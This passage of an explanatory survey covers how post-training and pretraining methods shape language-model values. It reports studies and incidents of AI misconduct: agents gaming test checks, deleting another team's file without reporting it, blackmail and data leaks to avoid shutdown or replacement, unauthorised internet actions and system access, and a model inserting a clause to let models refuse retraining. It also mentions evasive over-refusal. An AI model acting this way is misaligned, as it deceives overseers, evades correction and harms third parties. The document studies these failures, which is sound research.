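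Nobody in this dispute has collected human answers to the same requests, which would show whether people also converge on rivers. Comparisons between finished models also cannot show how much of the similarity comes from post-training. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and text written by other models as possible sources, but they do not determine the cause.

### When less variety is an improvement

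Readers may prefer the narrower output. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, a language model judged pairs of stories and chose those of the finished Think and Instruct models over the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the effective number of stories had fallen from 6.9 to about 2.6. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety on this task, but their stories won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's. Post-training is a clear gain for someone who wants one good story, but the loss of variety hurts people who want many stories and readers who encounter the same one repeatedly.

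Measures of variety can also give poor outputs high scores, since nonsense is highly varied. Karouzos and colleagues cite a study by Shypula and others that counted only high-quality outputs and found that preference-tuned models were more diverse than base models. A base model may produce a wide range of answers, few of them usable. Which model is more diverse by this measure will depend on the task and on the evaluator's threshold for quality.

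Fine-tuning does not have to reduce variety either. Skobelev and colleagues define a collision ratio, which is the chance that two of a model's answers match divided by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model is too repetitive, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, with about 2 to 4 billion parameters, on real responses to three large social surveys. Three of the models began with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. For human solutions to programming problems, they used a graded measure of similarity instead of exact matches. The models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 with fine-tuning.

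Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. If p is the distribution of human answers and q the model's, the chances of a match differ by at most

√KL(p ‖ q)

Supervised fine-tuning reduces this KL divergence, so a model that fits its data closely enough must reproduce the variety in that data. This is consistent with Springer and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on narrow data makes a model narrow, because the model copies the data in both cases. The result does not guarantee variety after preference training, which optimizes for high scores and has no human distribution to match.

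### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalised sampling, changes only the prompt. The user asks for five answers with a probability for each, and can request unusual ones by requiring every probability to be below 0.10. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any request. The most typical reply to "tell me a joke" is one particular joke, but a typical reply to a request for five jokes with their probabilities contains several different jokes.

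In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method produced outputs that varied in meaning 1.6 to 2.1 times as much as those from a direct request. After DPO, Tulu 3 kept 67% of its base model's variety with the method and 24% without it.

| | Direct request | Request for a list | Verbalised sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

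For jokes, asking for five at once gave nearly all of the benefit. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) similarly reports that verbalised sampling did about as well as or worse than a plain request for all the answers. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o's coverage with up to 50 answers was 89.8% with the plain request and 84.3% when the same prompt also asked for probabilities. The probabilities seem to help more with poems and stories than with lists of facts.

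Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is run cannot solve diversity collapse on their own. They tested one such change, switching off Think's reasoning, and it restored variety on almost no tasks. Prompts that ask for several answers do restore some variety, but Springer and colleagues found that they left a substantial gap between tuned models and their base models, so the conclusion may still be right.

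A prompt also contains no information about what the model gave other users. Mozo Quesada and colleagues examined the names of 88,919 characters in stories by 20 models. With ordinary prompts, two characters had the same name 7.3% of the time, as they would if there were only about 14 equally common names. When the overused names were banned, other names became common instead, and the proportion of names that real people have fell by more than half.

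Mozo Quesada and colleagues reduced the repetition of names in model-written stories by 95%, to a 0.4% chance of a match. They had the model write the story with blanks for the names, propose several sets of names with probabilities, and fill the blanks from a set that had rarely been used, according to a running count. The method works because names are easy to count and replace, and the team does not claim that it makes plots or styles more varied.

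### Changing the training

Developers can intervene earlier by using a wider range of fine-tuning examples. Karouzos and colleagues advise against taking answers from only one or two models when variety matters. They doubt that better data would be enough, because Think and Instruct ended with similarly low variety despite being trained on different examples. Skipping supervised fine-tuning and DPO preserves variety but lowers quality too much for most uses, since the RL-Zero models solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems.

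Other methods change the preference data or the reward. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Diverse Preference Optimization selects preference pairs by rarity as well as quality, so that training can favour good but unusual answers. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes further methods that give more weight to unique answers or reward novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. All of these methods need some measure of variety, and a policy can exploit a poor measure. For example, rewarding varied wording could produce more models like Olmo 3 Think, which tells much the same story in different words.

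In Springer and colleagues' method, annotation-anchored training, developers begin each pretraining document with a short description of its topic, field and main entities, so the model learns to produce a wide range of such descriptions. The fine-tuning examples also have descriptions, but the model is not trained to predict them. It learns to write a good answer for a given description without learning to favour the subjects in the fine-tuning data. In use, the model first generates a description and then an answer that fits it.

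The best of these models lost about a sixth as much variety as models with ordinary fine-tuning. For stories, a version with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap to the base model, and larger models benefited more. The method requires annotated pretraining documents, so a developer cannot simply apply it to a finished model. Springer and colleagues designed it for supervised fine-tuning, and preference training could still narrow the choice of descriptions if it gave high rewards to only a few of them.

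## Rewards from written principles, AI judges and automatic checks

With better annotation, fairer aggregation and more varied training data, the reward still comes from annotators' choices. Developers have also replaced those choices with an AI judge that applies written instructions or a program that tests the answer. Both avoid some of the errors annotators make, but people still decide what the judge or program should check.

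### Constitutional AI

The best-known replacement came from the Anthropic group that had collected HH-RLHF. Their earlier assistant often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions and could then stay evasive for the rest of the conversation, because crowd workers had rewarded evasion. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm.

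"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" used a list of 16 written principles about harm, which it called a constitution. The method also needed an assistant that RLHF had already made helpful and 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People wrote about 42,500 of these prompts, and a model wrote the rest.

In the first stage, the helpful assistant answers a prompt, criticises its own answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. One prompt was a request for ways to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The first answer recommended going at busy hours and taking small items, while the first revision advised against theft and suggested food banks. The team ran four rounds of critique and revision for each prompt, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers.

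In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model reads both along with one principle, such as an instruction to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities it gives to the two answers become the label. The team trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons, together with 135,296 human comparisons that supplied all the helpfulness labels, and then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning.

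Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels. It was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections. However, the workers in this test were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, while the human labels used to train the other assistants came from an earlier period when workers simply chose the more harmless answer. The comparison therefore tested AI feedback and better instructions together, and new human labels collected under the new instructions might have closed part of the gap.

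A developer who uses written principles can change the objective by editing a sentence and generating new labels. Annotator fatigue cannot affect the labels for harm. Outsiders can also read the principles, whereas Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of private human comparisons.

But a short text leaves much for the feedback model to interpret. The model's judgment of what a wise and polite person would say depends on what it learned in pretraining, and Christian and colleagues showed that base models differ in the values they pass on to reward models. The written critiques are also poor explanations of why the answers improved. Many were inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, skipping them made no noticeable difference to how harmless the revisions were.

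Over-optimisation remains possible. After too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. Rewriting some principles to discourage such reactions seemed to help.

An overconfident judge can make the problem worse. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, it gave nearly all its probability to one answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 99% label corresponds to a score gap of log(99), or 4.6, and a 60% label to a gap of only 0.41. The team kept these labels between 40% and 60% because, without a limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

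In the second stage of Constitutional AI, only the feedback model reads the principles. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI used deliberative alignment for reasoning models such as o1, and in this method the model being trained also refers to the written safety policies. A model that reasons from a text can still misread it, and it has to improvise in cases the text doesn't cover.

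### AI and human labels on the same task

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a more direct comparison at Google. They used existing pairs of answers to train one reward model on people's choices and another on the choices of PaLM 2 Large, a language model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Each reward model was then used to train a copy of the much smaller PaLM 2 XS, and people judged the results.

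The AI judge's choice depended partly on which answer came first, so the team labelled every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge prefers an answer with 70% probability when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label is 55%.

| People's preference | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback over supervised fine-tuning alone | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback over supervised fine-tuning alone | 73% | 64% |
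| AI feedback over human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| Direct scoring by an AI judge over supervised fine-tuning alone | 74% | 66% |

The small differences between AI and human feedback were not statistically significant. In a third task, people rated 88% of answers as harmless when the model was trained with AI feedback, 76% with human feedback and 64% with supervised fine-tuning alone. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Adding AI labels to the human ones did not improve results further.

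AI labels can thus match crowd workers' labels when other people judge the outcome. This test cannot detect errors that people share, because it measures success by people's approval. For example, both kinds of feedback made answers longer, although both still beat supervised fine-tuning after the team corrected for length.

The last row of the table comes from a method with no reward model. During training, the judge gives probabilities to the scores from 1 to 10, and the reward is their average:

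s = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

The team then rescaled s to between −1 and 1. A reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and the policy can move away from the kind of text they cover. The judge was not trained on such a set, though a policy can still exploit the judge's faults. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, so a model can improve by learning from its own judgements.

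Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs a dollar or more, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. He also offers a rule of thumb that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data are consistent but biased. Noise is easier to remove because independent mistakes largely cancel out, whereas an AI judge that always rates its own writing style higher will repeat that mistake however often a developer runs it. But the rule understates human bias, since annotators share a preference for length, confidence and agreement.

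AI judges can differ widely in how often they agree with human experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts assessed each of 100 samples from a research-planning task. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts' majority 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed 50.0% of the time, hardly better than chance.

Developers can keep some human labels to correct an AI judge. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats the judge's labels as biased and uses human-labelled pairs to adjust for the bias. This worked better than mixing the two kinds of label. According to Lambert, other researchers send the hardest pairs to people and leave the rest to a model.

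### Scoring against a rubric

A constitution applies the same principles to every prompt, while a rubric is a checklist for one prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. One item requires exactly five artefacts, which a judge can count. Another requires the answer to convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery", and judging that depends on taste as much as comparing two answers does.

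Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a reward. An AI judge decides whether answer y to prompt x meets each criterion, so that c_j is 1 or 0, and each criterion has a weight w_j:

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

The team gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a common mistake, such as misinformation, had a weight of 0.9. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria and one of each other kind, so the weights total 3.9. An answer that leaves out one essential fact scores 2.9/3.9, or 0.74. An answer that includes every fact but adds some misinformation scores 3.0/3.9, or 0.77. The second answer scores higher because of the weights chosen, and choosing them involves a value judgement about which answer is better.

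A second version, which gave the best results overall, avoids fixed weights by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, a model trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on the judge's ratings without a rubric. However, GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards in training and graded the test, so the policy may partly have learned to produce what that judge rates highly. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers, the gain was 7%.

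Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on HealthBench prompts to see what makes a rubric useful, using reference answers in place of expert guidance.

| What the AI judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

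A rubric that a model wrote without expert guidance raised the score by 8.1 points, and the reference answer added another 3.9. Breaking the judgement into parts therefore helped on its own, but human knowledge improved the result further.

Annotators' comparisons can also shape the rubric. *OpenRubrics* (2025) has a model infer criteria from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps a rubric only if it reproduces the human choice. If annotators chose an answer for its length, a criterion that rewards length could pass this filter. Biases inside a reward model are hard to find, but a reader could at least see this criterion in the rubric.

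Policies exploit both judges' errors and gaps in the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested trained policies with three judges from different model families. Some policies had earned credit for criteria that stronger judges marked as unmet. Training with a better judge greatly reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. When a rubric omitted important faults, judges preferred the trained model if they used the rubric and the base model if they did not.

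Exploits of rubric-based rewards resemble those of ordinary RLHF. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, padding and answers that praise themselves.

### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the judge with a verifiable reward, as Olmo 3's developers did for most prompts. A program checks the output and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Gunjal and colleagues describe this as a rubric with a single criterion.

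A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws several answers to the same problem and compares each reward with the average of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, so training makes it more likely, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

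When an automatic check rewards a correct answer, such as 408 for 17 × 24, the reward does not depend on an annotator's background, mood or preference for lists. The policy gets no extra reward for sounding confident or agreeing with the user. The reward also contains no learned model of human preferences that the policy could exploit.

Even so, a check covers only what its author thought to test. A model can reach a correct number through faulty reasoning, and a program can pass its tests while being insecure or as tangled as the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

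Questions of value have no answer key for a program to check against. It can confirm that a eulogy has 300 words and spells the dead man's name correctly, but not that the jokes suit the family. It also cannot decide how much risk of misuse justifies refusing a question about chemistry. A developer could poll people and treat the majority view as correct, but the reward would then depend again on whom the developer asked and how it combined their votes.

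### Cheating on the checks

Models can also exploit programs that check their answers. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, a coding agent might write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs.

Training can spread such behaviour because a successful cheat and an honest answer both earn a reward of 1. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, every answer with that reward becomes more likely relative to the failures by the same factor, e^(1/β), which is about 55 at β = 0.25. The ratio of the cheat's probability to the honest answer's therefore stays as it was in the reference model.

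| | Easier problem, before | After | Harder problem, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 20% | 85% | 1% | 21% |
| Successful cheat | 2% | 9% | 2% | 42% |
| Failure | 78% | 6% | 97% | 37% |

In this invented example, the policy initially cheats equally often on both problems. On the harder one, cheating becomes the most common outcome because honest solutions were rare at the start. Actual training could turn out better or worse, since many developers drop the KL penalty and a policy may reuse a successful cheat on other problems.

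Finished models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rates in December 2026 ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

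Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a wide confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal says it pays for the public tests itself. The results show that a very capable model can have a low cheating rate, but they cannot show which training method causes cheating, because the models differ in their pretraining data, fine-tuning, rewards and safeguards.

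The UK government's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five frontier models it examined in cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The models called their conduct wrong less than half the time when researchers asked them about it afterwards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and it treats the measured rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor checking for cheating could miss cases.

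Whether a model cheats also depends on the circumstances in which it is used. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When some of these agents later worked on a new problem with no shared record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had never seen a cheat. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it.

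A faulty check can affect a model's behaviour beyond the task being checked. Faisal reports that Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misbehaviour.

### Prohibitions and preferences

Programs and rubrics work best when a mistake is easy to define. Quan Cheng builds on this in a March 2026 position paper on negative constraints, arguing more generally that prohibitions are easier to train than preferences.

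What makes one answer better than another depends on the user, the purpose and many interacting qualities, so no finite set of comparisons can specify it. A prohibition, such as one against inventing citations, can be checked separately and means the same in every context. Each new prohibition only removes answers, and Cheng argues that with enough of them, almost any remaining answer will be acceptable. The paper cites experiments in which penalising wrong solutions without rewarding correct ones matched PPO on mathematics tests.

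Those experiments show that negative feedback can be enough when a program can recognise every mistake. Many important prohibitions are less clear-cut. Whether an answer is harmful depends on who is asking and why, a dependence on context that Cheng also attributes to preferences. Prohibitions can also conflict. A rule against revealing private information and a rule against concealing a danger may together exclude every answer to a question about a violent neighbour.

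Constitutional AI only partly fits Cheng's description of it as a success for prohibitions. The critiques in the first stage look for faults, but in the second stage the feedback model chooses the better of two answers, sometimes by the standard of a wise and friendly person, and the labels for helpfulness are ordinary human preferences. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, Claude 1.3 almost always admitted to mistakes it had not made when a user challenged it, yet Cheng cites that study for the claim that Claude is less sycophantic than models trained mainly with RLHF.

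A model that replies "I don't know" to everything breaks very few prohibitions. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive preferences, and would use prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. This narrower proposal is plausible and easy to test. One group of annotators could mark errors in a set of answers, and another could choose the better answers from the same set. A developer could then train a model on each group's labels and compare the two models.

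### Who writes the principles

Replacing annotators shifts influence to whoever writes the instructions. Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and think a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. They also argue that every general AI system follows some set of principles, even if its developers never write them down.

Companies now publish their written principles. Anthropic has updated the constitution it uses for Claude, and OpenAI's Model Spec states how its models should behave. Publication lets outsiders object to a specific rule, which they cannot do with a private set of comparisons. It does not give them a say in choosing the rules, and *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) calls Anthropic's approach "private" constitutional AI.

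Anthropic has also experimented with public input. Lambert describes how outside groups wrote principles and the company trained models on them to see how the models' behaviour changed. Someone still has to choose the participants, combine their proposals and pick the model that will interpret the combined principles.

The roles that Coyne distinguishes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* also apply to people who write principles. Staff who write a constitution extend the company's judgement, while a public group could supply evidence or, under the conditions Coyne sets, hold authority. A rule can be correct even if the people who wrote it had no authority to make it.

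The judge's training also reflects human choices. Bai and colleagues compared answers using a pretrained model and sometimes an assistant trained on human feedback, so the people who wrote the training text and provided the labels influenced how the judge applied the principles. With verifiable rewards, developers make similar choices about which tasks to include and what the tests measure. A company that trains heavily on coding problems and lightly on difficult conversations has set a priority that no annotator expressed.

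A published constitution does not show how an AI judge applies it. Two judges given the same principle about respecting a user's autonomy could differ on whether to warn someone who plans to stop taking a medicine. Developers could reveal such differences by publishing the principles with a sample of the judge's decisions and the cases where human reviewers overruled it.

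## Shaping values through pretraining and explanatory documents

A developer can also turn written principles into training text, so that the model learns to predict documents about how it should behave and why. If post-training mostly selects among characters and habits that a base model already has, changing the base model gives post-training better ones to select from. Changing the base model might also improve reward models, which inherit some values from the language models they are built on.

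### Labelling text during pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to imitate the insults, leaked addresses and bad code in its training data, and large models are slow to forget what they have learned. Removing all such text makes the model less capable, so the team kept the text and labelled it.

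In their most successful method, conditional training, an automatic scorer rates every sentence or line of code. The training program puts a "good" marker before each segment that reaches a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest, and the model learns to predict text and markers together. To use the model, a developer starts it off with the good marker. If the model learned this perfectly, it would write a segment x with probability

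π(x | good) = π(x) · P(good | x) / P(good)

where P(good | x) is 1 for segments that reach the threshold and 0 for the others. If 95% of ordinary text is good, each acceptable segment becomes about 1.05 times as likely and the rest disappear. RLHF, by contrast, keeps favouring higher scores among answers that are already acceptable.

The team trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It roughly matched ordinary pretraining on language tests but did worse on programming. In another experiment, the amount of personal information the models produced per character was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels only in the last half and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth.

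Labelling from the start also gave the model two or ten times as many labelled tokens, so the experiment does not separate the effect of early labels from that of more labels. It also does not show that the method beats RLHF. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it was not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. They used the same scorers in training and testing, so any fault a scorer missed could remain in the model without affecting the results. All the models still produced worse text when another language model searched for prompts to provoke it.

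### Documents about AI systems

Automatically labeling sentences as good or bad for a model's values is harder than detecting email addresses. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead changed the material about AI in the training text. Science fiction and safety research on the web contain many accounts of AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model told that it is an AI assistant might behave as those accounts suggest, which the team calls self-fulfilling misalignment.

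They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining. One model had the original data. For another, a blocklist removed material about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more had the original data plus about 1% of artificial documents, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose either well or badly. Language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents, in forms such as news articles, lectures and film plots.

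The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the AI's own goals. The artificial documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the team wrote none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the harmful action.

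| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad choices added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good choices added | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about good choices helped more than removing text about AI, and it helped just as much on scenarios the documents did not cover. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the second set differs only modestly from the first.

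All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the original data still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, and the one trained with documents about good choices did so 9% of the time, so post-training did not erase the difference. But post-training also made the model trained with documents about bad choices better than the one trained on the original data, possibly because bad behaviour is easier to train away when a model represents it clearly.

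Post-training slightly raised the rate of harmful choices in the model that started with the lowest rate. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples, which dealt mainly with toxic language and dangerous requests rather than AI systems seeking power. They trained each version only once and used no reinforcement learning. Their documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave more widely.

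### Explaining the examples

Documents can also affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining why an assistant prefers certain cheeses. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to affordability, and the second's to a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which favoured, for instance, cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

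The conversations were consistent with either explanation, and the documents determined which one the model applied to new subjects. Preference data have the same ambiguity because a comparison shows which response the annotator preferred but not why.

Li and colleagues then wrote a specification of how a model should think about its own replacement, and trained Qwen models on documents about it. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can leak data or put an employee in danger to prevent this. Training on the documents and then fine-tuning on simple conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%, respectively. With many more such conversations, however,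 Qwen3 did about as well without the documents.

The team also compared three specifications with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one also explained the reasons for them, and one added detailed subrules. Both additions reduced harmful actions. With the rules alone, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding subrules reduced this to 12%, and adding reasons reduced it to 2%.

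### Advice and stories in Claude's training

Anthropic has used similar methods on its production models. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary RLHF conversations without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining about what an AI would do in a dramatic story. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

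The team fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it took the harmful action in dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with harmful actions filtered out | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | 3% |
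| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

An AI judge selected the training answers that led to the 15% result. Selecting them with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well. The team suspects that this model was poor at assessing conduct in such situations because ordinary conversations would have taught it little about them.

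In the advice data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant discussed what to do. Claude then rewrote each reply using the relevant part of its constitution. Without that rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, so the data needed good answers as well as conversations about ethics.

A separate automated audit looked for misconduct in a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best overall, while training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in the audit. One likely reason is that a model can learn to avoid the one kind of trap in those dilemmas without learning a principle that applies elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose production training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training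 on the test also removes a warning sign for developers, because the score improves while the wider problem remains.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fiction about AI systems behaving well. Training on a large set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. Many stories described difficult everyday conversations and narrated how the character kept calm or set a boundary. The team does not know whether that psychological detail matters or whether any stories about a kind AI would work as well. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

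Training on documents taught models the constitution's content better than training on conversations with the same content. But models trained on the documents answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and even Opus 4.5 showed this gap. A model can evidently learn what Claude is supposed to value without fully applying it to itself.

### How widely the training generalises

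Seven months after these results, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at the same company, gave a less favourable assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey thinks that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement in a post about research priorities, whereas Kutasov and colleagues measured how particular datasets changed the behaviour of experimental models in three fictional dilemmas and an automated audit.

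Incidents outside those tests support Lindsey's concern. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had also reported three cases in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems without permission. Testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

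Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) later described less serious cases. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the effects were minimal.

Anthropic had applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 was presumably trained with them. The methods may still have made misconduct rarer, but nobody has published a comparison with a Mythos 5 trained without them. Kutasov and colleagues never expected the methods to be sufficient, and say they would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning tasks encouraged cheating.

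There is also evidence of wider generalisation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise post-training fixes for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Public benchmarks already measure these problems, whereas the incidents involved long technical tasks that reveal faults a benchmark's designers may not have anticipated.

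A model can also behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Kutasov and colleagues reduced this risk by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, which newer base models may have learned about from the web. A model's stated reasons cannot conclusively show why it behaved well, because fine-tuning on well-reasoned answers teaches it to write good reasons as well as to act on them. Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and proposes inspecting their internal activity directly.

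### Costs and control of the texts

Pretraining is much harder to repeat than preference training, which can be rerun on a finished base model. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, or 13 days on 64 of them, for a model far smaller than the leading ones. Adding documents near the end avoids most of that computation. The team tested this by adding good examples only in a short extra stage after midtraining, using about a tenth as many artificial tokens. The finished model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples were present throughout. Average scores on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 47% with the late documents and to 45% with documents throughout.

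Askell and Carlsmith wrote much of Claude's constitution, and language models then produced the training documents based on it. The cheese experiment shows that whoever supplies the explanation can change what a model learns from harmless-looking examples. A model that writes the documents can also change their message.

Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to help create documents that would make a model more willing to accept correction, even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause that allowed a model to refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it had seen, although the same technique had instilled other unlikely beliefs. This is one user's anecdote, and the clause may not have caused the failure. Claude had put the clause in the prompts for generating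 the documents, where a person could find it. A similar change in some of 15 million finished documents would be much harder to find, since no one could read them all.
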